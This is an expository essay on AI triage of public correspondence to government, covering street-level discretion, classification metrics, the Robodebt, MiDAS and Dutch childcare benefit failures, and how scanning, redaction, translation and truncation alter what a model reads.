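# AI Triage of Letters to Government: Who Decides, and Whether the Request Survives

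## What officials decide when they read a letter

Members of the public write to government about broken boilers, late benefit payments, planning applications, parking fines and proposed laws. Somebody has to work out what each writer wants, how soon the message needs attention and which office should deal with it. This sorting is called triage, and it includes deciding which messages get no individual reply. Public bodies have begun to use language models for parts of this work. These are computer systems trained on large amounts of text to classify, summarise or write it. Some are small and only put a message into one of a dozen categories, while others are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

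The volume of work explains the appeal of AI triage. Straub, Hashem and colleagues estimated in *AI for bureaucratic productivity* that UK central government carries out about one billion transactions a year with citizens, of which 143 million are complex but repetitive. Saving one minute on each of those 143 million would free roughly 1,200 person-years of work annually. The estimate is rough because the researchers found recorded volumes for only 118 of the 377 services they examined and inferred most of the rest from visits to web pages. It also covers transactions other than letters, such as passport applications, and leaves out local councils and the health service.

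### The clerk as policymaker

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), a study of American public services, is the standard account of what front-line officials do. It gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public employees who deal with citizens directly and have substantial discretion over their cases. The main examples were teachers, police officers, social workers and lower-court judges. Lipsky argued that the same conditions shape these very different jobs. Time and money are always short, the agency's goals are vague or conflicting, and success is hard to measure. Most clients have nowhere else to go, so an agency loses little when they give up in frustration.

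Adding capacity does not end the shortage, because demand grows with it. Lipsky compares this to the Long Island Expressway, where new lanes drew more drivers until the road was jammed again, with more cars than before. By this argument, a council that starts answering its letters faster should expect to get more of them.

People in this position cope by inventing routines. They ration through queues, waiting lists and awkward opening hours, or by not telling people what they could ask for. An agency that accepts complaints only in writing, and not by telephone, is already rationing, because it deters both frivolous complaints and complaints from people who would have protested if it had been easier.

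Officials also simplify. Lipsky describes a study by Carl Hosticka of lawyers in two legal services offices for people too poor to hire a lawyer. The lawyers began with a general intake form, then moved to a more detailed one that the office secretary had chosen as the most likely fit. Clients kept trying to tell their stories in their own way. The average interview lasted 35 minutes, during which the client interrupted 3.8 times and the lawyer 10.4 times. The lawyers were fitting each new person to a type of case they already knew, and because they based their questions on that type, the answers tended to confirm it.

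Lipsky's central claim is that these routines and coping devices "effectively become the public policies" that the workers carry out. If a housing office's staff always leave handwritten letters until last, that is the office's policy towards people who write by hand, whatever its published rules are.

It is unclear whether Lipsky's theory applies to a clerk who opens letters and never meets anyone. His definition requires regular dealings with citizens, and he notes that most people encounter government through a teacher or a police officer, not by writing to a politician. But he also covers the receptionists, clerks and secretaries who screen the public for more senior officials. They tell callers where to go and judge informally whether a case is worth pursuing, and Lipsky treats this as a real exercise of power even where rules and supervisors limit it.

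### Discretion and delegation

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among permitted courses of action, including whether and how soon to act. Some of it is formal, where the rules expressly leave a choice to the official, such as whether to grant a hardship payment. Officials also exercise practical discretion when they decide what a letter is about, how urgent it is, and whether it needs an answer. Most of these practical choices appear in no statute, and tightening the rules may not affect them.

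In December 1968, for example, Boston's housing authority, under federal pressure to integrate its projects by race, adopted a rule meant to limit its staff's discretion. Applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the most vacancies, and anyone who refused went to the bottom of the list. Many employees disliked the rule, and they particularly wanted to keep looking after the elderly white tenants who filled the better projects. So they told favoured applicants how to have a case treated as an emergency, and processed everybody else routinely. They also stretched the provisions for exceptions. Files went missing, and staff could help a favoured applicant by finding the right one. The rule had removed most of the staff's formal choice over who lived where, but they regained it through their control of the paperwork.

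Social work scholars have since disagreed about whether managers and rulebooks ended this kind of discretion. Evans and Harris argue in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion* that claims of its end are exaggerated.

Delegation means handing a choice to someone else while keeping formal responsibility for it, and it can happen without a signed agreement. Lipsky mentions doctors who let ward attendants settle dosages and judges who in effect leave sentencing to probation officers, though the doctor and the judge still put their names to the result. A public body that installs a sorting system is also delegating. Some of the choice goes to people its officials may never meet, such as whoever wrote the list of categories or picked the score at which a message counts as urgent. Theorists of earlier computer systems argued that automation generally moves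 discretion towards system designers.

### One tenant's letter

Suppose that a tenant in England writes to the council that owns her flat:

> The damp in the back bedroom has come back and there is mould behind the bed. My son sleeps in there and it is making his asthma worse. Please can you get the wall repaired by 15 January. We do not want to move, he has only just settled at his school.

A person who opens this letter makes at least five choices before anybody takes what a lawyer would call a decision.

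One thing officials decide is the letter's topic. The letter is about damp, a repair, a child's health, an earlier repair that failed, and rehousing, but most filing systems allow only one topic. The choice can matter legally, because England now sets deadlines for social landlords to deal with dangerous homes. The rules are named after Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old who died in 2020 of a lung condition caused by mould in his home. His parents had told their landlord about the mould many times over three years, according to the government's guide for tenants, *Awaab's Law*. In their first phase the rules covered every emergency, but less immediate dangers only where the cause was damp or mould. Since 30 November 2026, landlords have faced similar deadlines for dangers such as fire and unsafe structures, according to MHCLG's *Social tenants get stronger protections from unsafe homes* (2026),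 published that day.

Officials also decide how urgent a letter is. MHCLG's *Awaab's Law* (2026), the housing ministry's advice to landlords on triage, separates emergencies from "significant" hazards. Landlords must make an emergency safe within 24 hours, but they have ten working days to investigate a significant hazard and five more to make the home safe. The ministry lists damp that affects a child's asthma as an example of an emergency, while widespread damp in a flat with two adults who report no particular vulnerability is a significant hazard. Half a sentence about the boy therefore determines whether the landlord has one day or three working weeks. The guidance deliberately sets no threshold for how much mould is too much. It tells landlords to use professional judgement, to take what tenants say about vulnerability generally at face value, and not to demand medical evidence. An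 official who noticed "damp" but missed "asthma" would put the letter in the slower queue and have no reason to suspect a mistake.

What the writer wants the council to do is harder to work out than it looks. She wants the wall repaired by 15 January, but an official who judged the urgency by that date would probably act too slowly, since the law may require a safe bedroom by tomorrow. Her last sentence asks for something not to happen, and it affects what the council does next, because a landlord who cannot make a home safe in time must offer the household somewhere else to stay, free of charge. She may be refusing a permanent transfer, or a fortnight in a hotel while builders replace the plaster, or she may be afraid that complaining will cost her the flat. The official could find out by phoning her.

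The official must also choose which office should handle the letter. The repairs team would book a plasterer, the complaints team would want to know why the damp came back, and the housing officer might think first about the school. Finally, the official decides whether to send a personal answer, a standard acknowledgement, or nothing before a surveyor visits.

None of these choices has to leave a record. If the repair is late, the tenant can complain to the landlord and then to the Housing Ombudsman, but she will probably never learn that someone filed her letter under routine maintenance.

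### What a language model does with the same letter

A language model can take over pieces of this work in three ways.

Classifying a letter means attaching one or more labels to it from a fixed list, the label set. A small classifier is trained on thousands of old letters that people have already labelled. Training adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches those labels as often as possible. The classifier then scores each label for a new letter, and the system files the letter under the highest-scoring label or raises an alarm when the score for "urgent" passes a threshold. A large general-purpose model can do the job with little or no special training. An official writes out the categories in ordinary language and adds the letter, and the model returns one of the categories. Neither method can put a letter in a category that isn't on the list. If the council's list has "damp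 and mould" and "transfer request" but nothing for "wants to stay put", the classification leaves out that part of the message.

Summarising works differently because the model writes new text, one fragment at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next fragment, given the letter and the words already produced, and the system picks one of the likelier ones. This favours sentences that look like good summaries of similar letters. "Tenant reports recurrent damp in bedroom and requests repair" is such a sentence. It is true, but it leaves out the asthma, the date and the wish to stay.

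The model drafts a reply one fragment at a time, as it does a summary, but with instructions to answer the letter instead of shortening it. The council may supply extra material, such as its repairs policy or example replies. The draft might promise a surveyor within ten working days, which is normal for damp but wrong in this case. Drafting a reply therefore involves deciding again how urgent the request is.

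Classification is the easiest of these jobs to score, and the usual scores are precision, recall and F1. Take 100 letters, of which ten are really urgent. A system flags twelve as urgent, and eight of the twelve deserve it. Precision is the share of flagged letters that were rightly flagged: 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of urgent letters that the system caught: 8 out of 10, or 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that sits closer to the lower figure:

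F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.67 × 0.80) ÷ (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

Accuracy alone would overstate how well this system works. It handled 94 of the 100 letters correctly, but a system that flagged nothing would have handled 90 correctly.

F1 has a weakness too, because it counts a false alarm and a missed letter as equally bad. Suppose a second system flags twenty letters and catches all ten urgent ones. Its precision is 0.50, its recall is 1.00 and its F1 is 0.67, lower than the first system's. But the first system missed two families, while the second made an official check ten letters that weren't urgent. To choose between them, a council has to weigh the harm of leaving families in damp bedrooms against the staff time spent on extra checks, and it can't settle that from the F1 score.

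All of these figures also depend on someone deciding which ten letters were urgent. When guidance sets no thresholds, two conscientious housing officers could disagree about a few of the letters.

### How good was the human reader?

The same arithmetic applies to a clerk, and there is no reason to assume that a clerk would score 1.00. The officials in Lipsky's book were slow because they had backlogs they could never clear, and they were also hurried. An observer of one criminal court found that it dealt with 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. Officials were sometimes biased too, as in Boston. In Chicago's hospital emergency rooms, black patients waited about three minutes longer than white patients, a gap too small for any one patient to notice and one that fell mainly on people whose cases were not emergencies. The Ishak family's landlord did nothing about their reports for three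 years, which may or may not have been a failure of reading. A council that compares its new software with an attentive, unhurried official is using a standard that its own staff did not meet.

Officials can be consistent even when they use their own discretion. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) examined records of homeless households in St. Louis from 2007 to 2014, when caseworkers allocated services without a formula. It first used very short decision trees, flowcharts at most four questions deep, to predict who would get a place in an emergency shelter and who would get the more intensive transitional housing. It scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random household that received a service above a random one that did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The short trees reached 0.76 for shelter and 0.87 for transitional housing, so simple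 rules of thumb predicted the decisions fairly well, much as Lipsky would have expected. Larger models reached 0.95 and 0.94, so the caseworkers were also consistently following patterns too complicated for a four-question flowchart.

Pokharel and colleagues treated the households for which the short trees predicted the wrong service as cases where caseworkers had used discretion. The system would typically have considered these households less vulnerable. Families whom caseworkers moved up from shelter to transitional housing stood to gain more from the move than families picked at random. Those whom they moved down did not stand to lose significantly more. Caseworkers had no predictions of these effects to consult, and seem to have drawn on what they knew.

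Nobody can observe how a household would have fared under the other service, so the benefits here are a model's estimates of whether it would have returned to the homelessness system. Consistent decisions can also be unfair. A caseworker who always sent one sort of family to the worse option would be very easy to predict, and the short trees include questions about sex and age. Still, the caseworkers' departures from the simple rules appear to have helped people, and a system that learned only those rules would not have given them that help.

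## How earlier automation took decisions away from caseworkers

In the 1960s, governments began moving decisions like those of the St. Louis caseworkers to computers. These machines stored records, compared figures and applied rules to forms with fixed boxes, but they could not make sense of a letter. They still changed who decided a case, and some failed badly enough that courts and public inquiries have since examined the failures.

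### From the caseworker to the system

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, give the standard theory of this change, based largely on two Dutch agencies. One awarded student grants, and its officials originally decided whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough to deserve help, and how much to pay. They guessed at the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They once gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department, after seeing a student arrive by car, decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

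Computers came to the grants office in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Each automated step forced the office to standardise the step before it. Printing decisions required standard categories, which required a standard assessment, which required standard information from students. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986 spelled out the assessment in detail, staff typed in students' forms and the computer decided alone. A person looked at the case only if the student formally objected. From the mid-1990s students increasingly entered their own data, and the typists' jobs began to disappear.

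Bovens and Zouridis divide this history into three types of organisation. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official handles the whole case and the computer only keeps the records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official works through a computer that guides the assessment, so the software settles much of the decision in advance. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles ordinary cases. The remaining staff design and maintain the systems, manage production, or answer questions and objections from the public.

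The other agency collected traffic fines. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let the driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a computer issued a fixed fine. The new law no longer allowed a reduction for drivers who could prove that a road sign had been missing. At first the agency left its telephone number off the notices because it did not think drivers should be able to reach it.

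The theory's central claim is that discretion moves to the people who turn the law into software. They must define vague terms, choose which data count and decide which systems to connect. The grants system, for example, used a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. When a designer misreads a rule, the system repeats the error in every case the rule applies to, not just in one official's cases.

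Bovens and Zouridis did not think the old officials were better. Software could not penalise a student for arriving by car, and research they cite found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems fully supported them. The same research found most errors where the support was incomplete, because officials relied on it too much. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suspected that the halfway, screen-level arrangement might be the worst of the three. Most AI triage of letters is also a halfway arrangement, in which software suggests and a person confirms.

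They worried more about rigidity, because a system that ignores circumstances can be as arbitrary as a biased official. They proposed hardship clauses, which let an agency depart from a rule when it produces an unjust result, and panels of citizens to review the system. They also wanted agencies to publish their decision trees, and suggested a charter guaranteeing that a member of staff would look at anyone's individual situation on request. Politicians had not openly debated whether the change at either Dutch agency was desirable.

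The theory covers only large agencies that make routine decisions under a legal framework, and it works best where the law consists of if/then rules. A rule like "If the parents' income is below this amount, pay that grant" is easier to turn into code than the task of working out what the tenant with the damp bedroom wants, which helps to explain why people handled letters for so long.

### Did officials really lose their discretion?

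Bovens and Zouridis revisited the theory with the legal scholar Marlies van Eck in *Automated Discretion* (2020). They found that the systems had grown and become connected. In 2014 computers decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit cases, and they decided about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The results fed into other agencies' decisions, so an error could spread from one agency to another. In the systems they studied, staff who withdrew a coded decision could not delete the code and could only add a note that it was wrong.

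Their account also complicates the idea that designers are in charge. The decision rules sat so deep in old software that even IT experts could not isolate them. At the fines agency, a small team of developers proposed changes that managers accepted or refused. Data analysts had also gained influence by looking for patterns that suggested whom to investigate or nudge. Ministers and senior managers still held the formal authority to approve all of this. The claim that discretion has moved to technical staff is therefore about how decisions are made in practice, not about formal authority, and Zouridis and his co-authors say it needs much more empirical research.

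They observed that Dutch tax officials still assessed small and medium-sized businesses themselves, but an algorithm chose which returns went to officials and which the computer would settle. This applies directly to triage, because an official can have complete freedom in deciding the cases they receive without having any say in which cases those are.

Other researchers found that front-line officials kept more freedom than the theory predicts. Zouridis and colleagues report a study in which inspectors strategically worked around their software to protect their own judgement. They also report that Jorna and Wagenaar, who studied Dutch subsidy offices, concluded that computers had hidden discretion without removing it. According to Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, the monitoring system in that study recorded what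 social workers decided but not how much choice they had exercised. A manager reading the records would have seen rules being followed.

Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, gave the two sides of this debate their usual names. The curtailment thesis is that technology reduces or abolishes front-line staff's discretion. The enablement thesis is that it gives staff and citizens additional resources for action. Both can be true in one council. A clerk who can search ten years of a tenant's correspondence in seconds can judge the tenant's latest letter better than before, but has less to judge with if the system replaces that letter with the label "damp, routine".

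Reviews of the research have not settled how far digital systems influence the discretion of front-line staff. Busch and Henriksen, in *Digital discretion*, reviewed 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017 on the use of computers to influence or replace front-line officials' judgement, which they call digital discretion. They suggest that it can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional values, which depend on expertise, and relational values, which depend on personal contact. The literature has since grown, and Johansson (2025) reviewed 168 articles in *Research on digital discretion*. Northcott (2025), in *Automating street-level discretion*, still called the extent of the influence unclear.

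Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) extended the argument to AI in *Artificial discretion as a tool of governance*, which proposed "artificial discretion" as a framework for managers deciding whether and how AI should add to or replace human judgement. Drawing on this and other studies, Goldsmith and Yang offer a rule of thumb that AI tends to reduce discretion in routine tasks and can support it in complex ones by supplying better data and predictions. Applying this seemingly sensible rule requires someone to decide first which tasks are routine, and this may not be obvious at first, since the tenant's letter looks like an ordinary repair request until it mentions her son's asthma.

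Philosophers also disagree about whether software can exercise discretion at all. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that the algorithm itself does not. On this view, the danger is that automation changes the relationships between people in ways that can reduce the discretion and commitment of those whom the law expects to decide. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that an AI system in public administration often resembles an indifferent street-level bureaucrat, and worries that such systems make an agency's moral attitudes too uniform.

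An auditor who followed McCann would look at the official who chose the categories or the threshold, while one who followed Vredenburgh would look at how people are treated across the whole caseload. Vredenburgh's point about uniformity has some support in the older theory. Bovens and Zouridis remarked that street-level offices usually had a mix of officials, some attending to the individual and others applying rules mechanically. A person who wrote twice might reach a more sympathetic official the second time. If one model reads all the post, it will probably make the same mistake both times.

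### The case for accountable discretion

Goldsmith and Yang are more hopeful than most of these writers. They argue that AI redistributes discretion between levels of an institution and could ease an old trade-off. The more freedom officials have to fit decisions to circumstances, the harder it is for an auditor to check those decisions against a common standard. If software supplied the relevant facts at the moment of decision and recorded who decided what and why, officials could have more freedom and supervisors could still check their work. They call this "accountable discretion".

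In Vital City's *Government AI, the Road to More Bureaucratic Discretion and Accountability*, Stephen Goldsmith, a Harvard professor and former deputy mayor of New York, describes a health inspector who fined a Queens restaurant owner for leaving mozzarella out of the refrigerator while he was making pizzas. Goldsmith argues that with better information, the inspector could have seen that this was a first problem in a clean kitchen and issued a warning. A supervisor could then look for patterns such as fines that correlated more closely with the owner's race than with the seriousness of the violation. SALER, software already in use in the Spanish region of Valencia, comes fairly close to this idea. It flags possible irregularities in public procurement, and civil servants treat its alerts as starting points that they can override.

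Goldsmith warns that most city data sit in old systems that do not connect and that managers may approve whatever the algorithm suggests, and says residents need a simple way to challenge a decision. Goldsmith and Yang's paper is mainly conceptual, and its improved inspector is hypothetical. The example also depends on the inspector being in the kitchen to check the software's account of the restaurant. An official who receives only a category and a two-line summary of a letter has no such check. For accountable discretion to work with correspondence, the official would need at least the original letter and time to read it.

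### Robodebt: a discrepancy becomes a debt

Robodebt is the common name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid social security benefits. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on it in July 2023. The report's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the scheme and the practice it replaced.

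The department had long compared the yearly pay that employers reported to the tax office with the earnings that people reported to the department while on benefits. Where the two disagreed, compliance officers reviewed the files with the strongest signs of overpayment, about 20,000 a year. An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to give precise details of the payments. The department might raise a debt only after that.

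Robodebt removed the officer's inquiry. It initially covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the department expected to handle most of them entirely online. A letter told the recipient to go online and explain the difference. If the person did not reply, sent details that failed to explain it, or agreed with the tax office's figure, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period. Where the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit in any fortnight, the system recorded an overpayment, and the department added a 10 percent penalty and pursued the debt.

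A simplified example, with invented figures, shows why this went wrong. Suppose that a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. She then studies for 13 fortnights, earns nothing and claims. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight. She owes nothing. But her employer has reported A$13,000 for the whole financial year, and averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights:

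A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight

The system now counts her as earning A$500 in each fortnight she claimed. It calculates an overpayment of half of A$200, or A$100, per fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$1,300, and the penalty brings it to A$1,430.

The law based entitlement on a person's actual earnings in each fortnight so that people received help when they had little or no income. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the Commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

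Departmental employees conceived the averaging scheme and put it to ministers in February 2015; it did not come from a programmer interpreting a vague term. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and the paper to ministers said that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legal changes. By early March, the version prepared for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging or legal risk, and it falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Much of the discretion that caseworkers lost had gone to senior officials and ministers, rather than to the system designers, where Bovens and Zouridis would lead one to look for it.

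### What happened to people's explanations

The scheme depended on recipients to correct its mistakes, but its design made this difficult. People had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had gone out of business. The staff who set up the system deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online. Some recipients could not upload their information, and at times the site went down. The system sometimes deleted income details that people had already declared.

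Many people never saw a letter, because the department wrote to addresses it had held for years. Only about 40 percent of people had made contact in trials in 2015, so the department had reason to expect that most people would not respond. Others logged on and confirmed a correct figure for their yearly earnings. Nobody had warned them that the system would spread this figure evenly across the period and raise a debt from the result. By 27 January 2017, 76 percent of the people in the online scheme, or 99,404 people, had debts based on this averaging.

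Under the old reviews, officials handled about 20,000 files a year. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week. By the end of that year newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The scheme continued for almost three more years.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government persisted with Robodebt despite numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The court found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. In 2020 the government decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and to refund repayments. A settlement of about A$112 million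 followed in 2021.

Documents that the Commission made public then supported a new allegation that senior public servants had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. Because the case settled, no trial tested the allegation. People whose debts were calculated from income details they had sent in are not eligible for payments.

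The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that government provide a clear route to review and a plain explanation of the process wherever it automates decisions. It also recommended publishing the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Bovens and Zouridis had called for similar openness in 2002. The Commission further recommended that agencies genuinely consult front-line staff when designing new programmes and give them better ways to report problems.

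### MiDAS: the computer finds fraud

Michigan had already made a similar mistake with its unemployment benefits. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency hired private contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, and launched it in October 2013. The system compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. When the two disagreed, it could determine, without staff reviewing the case, that the claimant had committed fraud. It could also spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, so someone who had lost a job halfway through seemed to have been working while claiming.

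MiDAS took a harder judgement away from caseworkers than Robodebt did. Overpayment can result from an honest mistake by the claimant or someone else, but fraud requires intent. An examiner would ordinarily have had to consider why the person gave the wrong information. MiDAS instead sent a questionnaire that asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and listed possible reasons for believing they were entitled to the money. The agency often sent these questions to online accounts that people had stopped using after they found work. Claimants had ten days to respond, and the system could treat silence as grounds for a finding of fraud. The penalty could reach four times the amount in dispute, plus interest, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

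The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. MiDAS alone had decided 40,195 of them, and 85 percent of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44 percent were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference in error rates does not measure the effect of staff involvement, but even the lower rate was unacceptably high. The state had refunded about $21 million by 2017. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages under the state constitution, and the state then settled their class action for $20 million.

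### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

People did far more of the work in the Dutch case. The Dutch tax administration paid childcare benefit to parents in advance and checked afterwards whether they were entitled to it. Parents had to show, among other things, that they had paid their own share of the cost. The administration read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not account for a few hundred euros might have to repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this reading until October 2019.

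Officials who thought a small error deserved only a small correction had no hardship clause to use, although Bovens and Zouridis had recommended such clauses before the benefit law existed. Parliament had passed the strict law, the tax administration had chosen the harshest reading of it, and judges had upheld that reading.

From 2013 the administration used a risk model to help decide which applications to check. The model was trained on earlier cases, and the applications it scored highest went to staff for inspection. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that it was unlawful and discriminatory for the model to take account of whether an applicant held Dutch nationality. When investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they could also stop the benefits of all the families who used it.

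The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 on more than 200 families who had lost their benefits in this way. The administration had stopped the payments before asking for proof. Parents sent in contracts, invoices and bank statements, which arrived but did them little good. Officials did not clearly tell them what was missing, and the parents' objections waited far beyond the legal time limits.

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned the following month. The state has since offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000. An error rate like Michigan's can't be calculated from that number, because it counts people rather than wrong decisions.

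### From benefit decisions to letters

None of these systems used a language model. Robodebt's central calculation was simple division, and the Dutch risk model scored applications but did not read what parents wrote. The three cases therefore cannot show how accurately AI can interpret a letter. A model that could read recipients' explanations might even have helped in Australia, if the department had been willing to act on the model's findings.

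These cases also don't show how often automation fails. They are famous because they went wrong, and the errors in Michigan look shocking partly because someone went back and counted them. The Dutch computers that decide most child benefit cases attract little attention. Estimating a failure rate would require records of the systems that worked as well as those that failed, and of how human officials performed before them.

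The cases are more useful as evidence of who makes the decisions when caseworkers no longer do. In Australia officials and ministers made the harmful choice, in Michigan an agency and its contractors did, and in the Netherlands a legislature, a tax administration and a court did. Software that carried out any of these policies without error would have produced the same injustice. A council buying a tool to sort its letters faces equivalent choices, including what the categories are, what happens to a letter that fits none of them, and what the system does when a person does not reply to a request for more information.

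The most important difference is that all three systems produced formal decisions, each stating a debt or stopping a payment, with an official notice and some right of appeal. Most triage of correspondence does not, so a tenant whose letter lands in the slower queue has no decision to contest. The harm in a single case will usually be smaller than that of a false accusation of fraud, though for a child with asthma it may not be, and it will be much harder to find. Australia could count 433,000 people because each had a debt on file, but a council would have to reread a sample of its letters to estimate how many it had misfiled.

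## What reaches the model: scans, redacted text and letters written with AI

The text that a sorting system receives may already differ from what the writer sent. Software may have scanned the letter, removed personal details, translated it or cut it short. On a website, a form may have limited the request to set options before the person pressed "send". A council that reread a sample of its letters would need to go back to the originals, because an official who checks only the text that the system received will not see what is missing.

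### Scanning and handwriting

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of a page into text. Older OCR programs work character by character. Many organisations are replacing them with vision-language models, which combine image recognition with a language model and therefore favour likely words. Such a model may replace a misspelled word with a more likely one.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured how often this happens. They corrupted about 5 percent of the characters in 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean web text and gave clean images of the pages to 15 systems. In one test they scrambled the middle letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". The older programs never changed a scrambled English word back to the original. Among the newer models, Gemini-3-Flash never did either, but Qwen3.5-4B restored 27 percent of the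 scrambled words, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for reading documents, restored 59 percent. Errors also spread to words that the researchers had left alone, which one model got wrong about seven times as often as on an uncorrupted page.

This often helps, since a housing office would rather receive "damp" than "dmap". It could do harm when a letter depends on an unlikely word, such as an unusual surname or street name. That is an inference, because Lee and colleagues tested ordinary words on printed pages. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar pattern in real historical documents from Uruguay, where vision-language models corrected some spelling mistakes and left others alone. An older program kept the original spelling but misread some characters, so an office can't avoid errors by keeping its old software.

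Handwriting is even harder for models to read. *BullingerDB* (2026) tested recognition models on a collection of historical letters and found that every model did worse on writers who appeared rarely in the collection. Using larger models did not remove the gap. For three of these writers, the character error rate was at least 50 percent. Almost everyone who writes to a council by hand is a rare writer in this sense, because the software was not trained on their handwriting.

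### Removing personal details

Public bodies sometimes remove personal details from a letter before a model processes it, to protect the writer's privacy. *AI Appeals Processor* (2026) describes a system for sorting citizens' appeals to a public authority, and the appeals it used had already had personal data removed. The letter scanner at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions also redacts personal details before it reads a letter.

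Redaction does the most damage to letters whose meaning depends on personal details. A tenant might write, "Please don't send Mark Ellis to my flat again. He lives with Paul Ellis, and I have an injunction against Paul." If software replaces each name with the word NAME, the letter still looks like a complaint about a repairman, but nobody can tell who must stay away or that the two men may be related. In the letter about the damp bedroom, a filter for health information would remove the boy's asthma, which shortens the landlord's deadline to 24 hours, and a filter for dates would remove 15 January.

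Whoever decides what the filter removes is therefore making part of the triage decision, probably while thinking only about privacy. In the appeals system, an operator confirms or corrects every label before an appeal is sent on, but can notice information lost to the filter only by reading the original appeal.

### Translation, dialect and second-language writing

Translation software can let people write to a government that does not work in their language. Kenya's eCitizen portal offers more than 22,000 services, mainly in English, which many Kenyans learn as a third language. *AI for eGovernance* (2026) argues that translation, summaries and chatbots could open the portal to more people. Even a rough translation may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise send nothing.

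However, machine translation gets significantly worse when the original contains errors, according to earlier studies cited in *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026). The office may also know little about the software it depends on. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) describes a US city that introduced an AI translator for text messages to the 911 emergency line. The researchers tried repeatedly to find out what kind of model it used but never became certain.

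Dialect poses a related problem. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), whose title is dialect for "Do you understand me?", warns that models favour the standard language they were mostly trained on. Automated public services could then misunderstand or ignore people who write in dialect. The paper does not measure whether this happens.

The more direct evidence comes from health messages, where a model also has to judge urgency from short free text. *Script Gap* (2025) compared messages in Indian languages written in native scripts and in Latin script. In one case, described as representative, the model understood both versions but gave them different triage decisions. An office that tested only whether its system understood the message would have missed this. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that changing the patient's gender or the tone of a description, while keeping the medical facts the same,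 shifted models' recommendations more than doctors'. Two tenants reporting the same mould could plausibly get different priorities if one sounded frightened and the other matter-of-fact.

People who write in a second language on a phone may also make typing errors. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on artificial second-language writing and typing errors, separately and together (*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*). On tasks with fixed answers, the combined effect was usually about the sum of the separate effects or smaller. On open-ended tasks, it varied more between models. A supplier that tests only for typing errors therefore learns little about how its system would handle a letter with both.

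### Long letters and short menus

Many small classifiers accept only a limited amount of text. BERT, the basis for many of them, takes at most 512 word fragments, or somewhat under 400 English words, and a simple system drops the rest. The letter about the damp bedroom would fit easily. But if someone described two years of unanswered phone calls and asked for a move to a ground-floor flat only in the last paragraph, the system would drop the request and might reasonably file the rest as a complaint about the call centre. Developers can avoid this by splitting a long letter into parts and classifying each one, or by using a large model, which can take in hundreds of pages.

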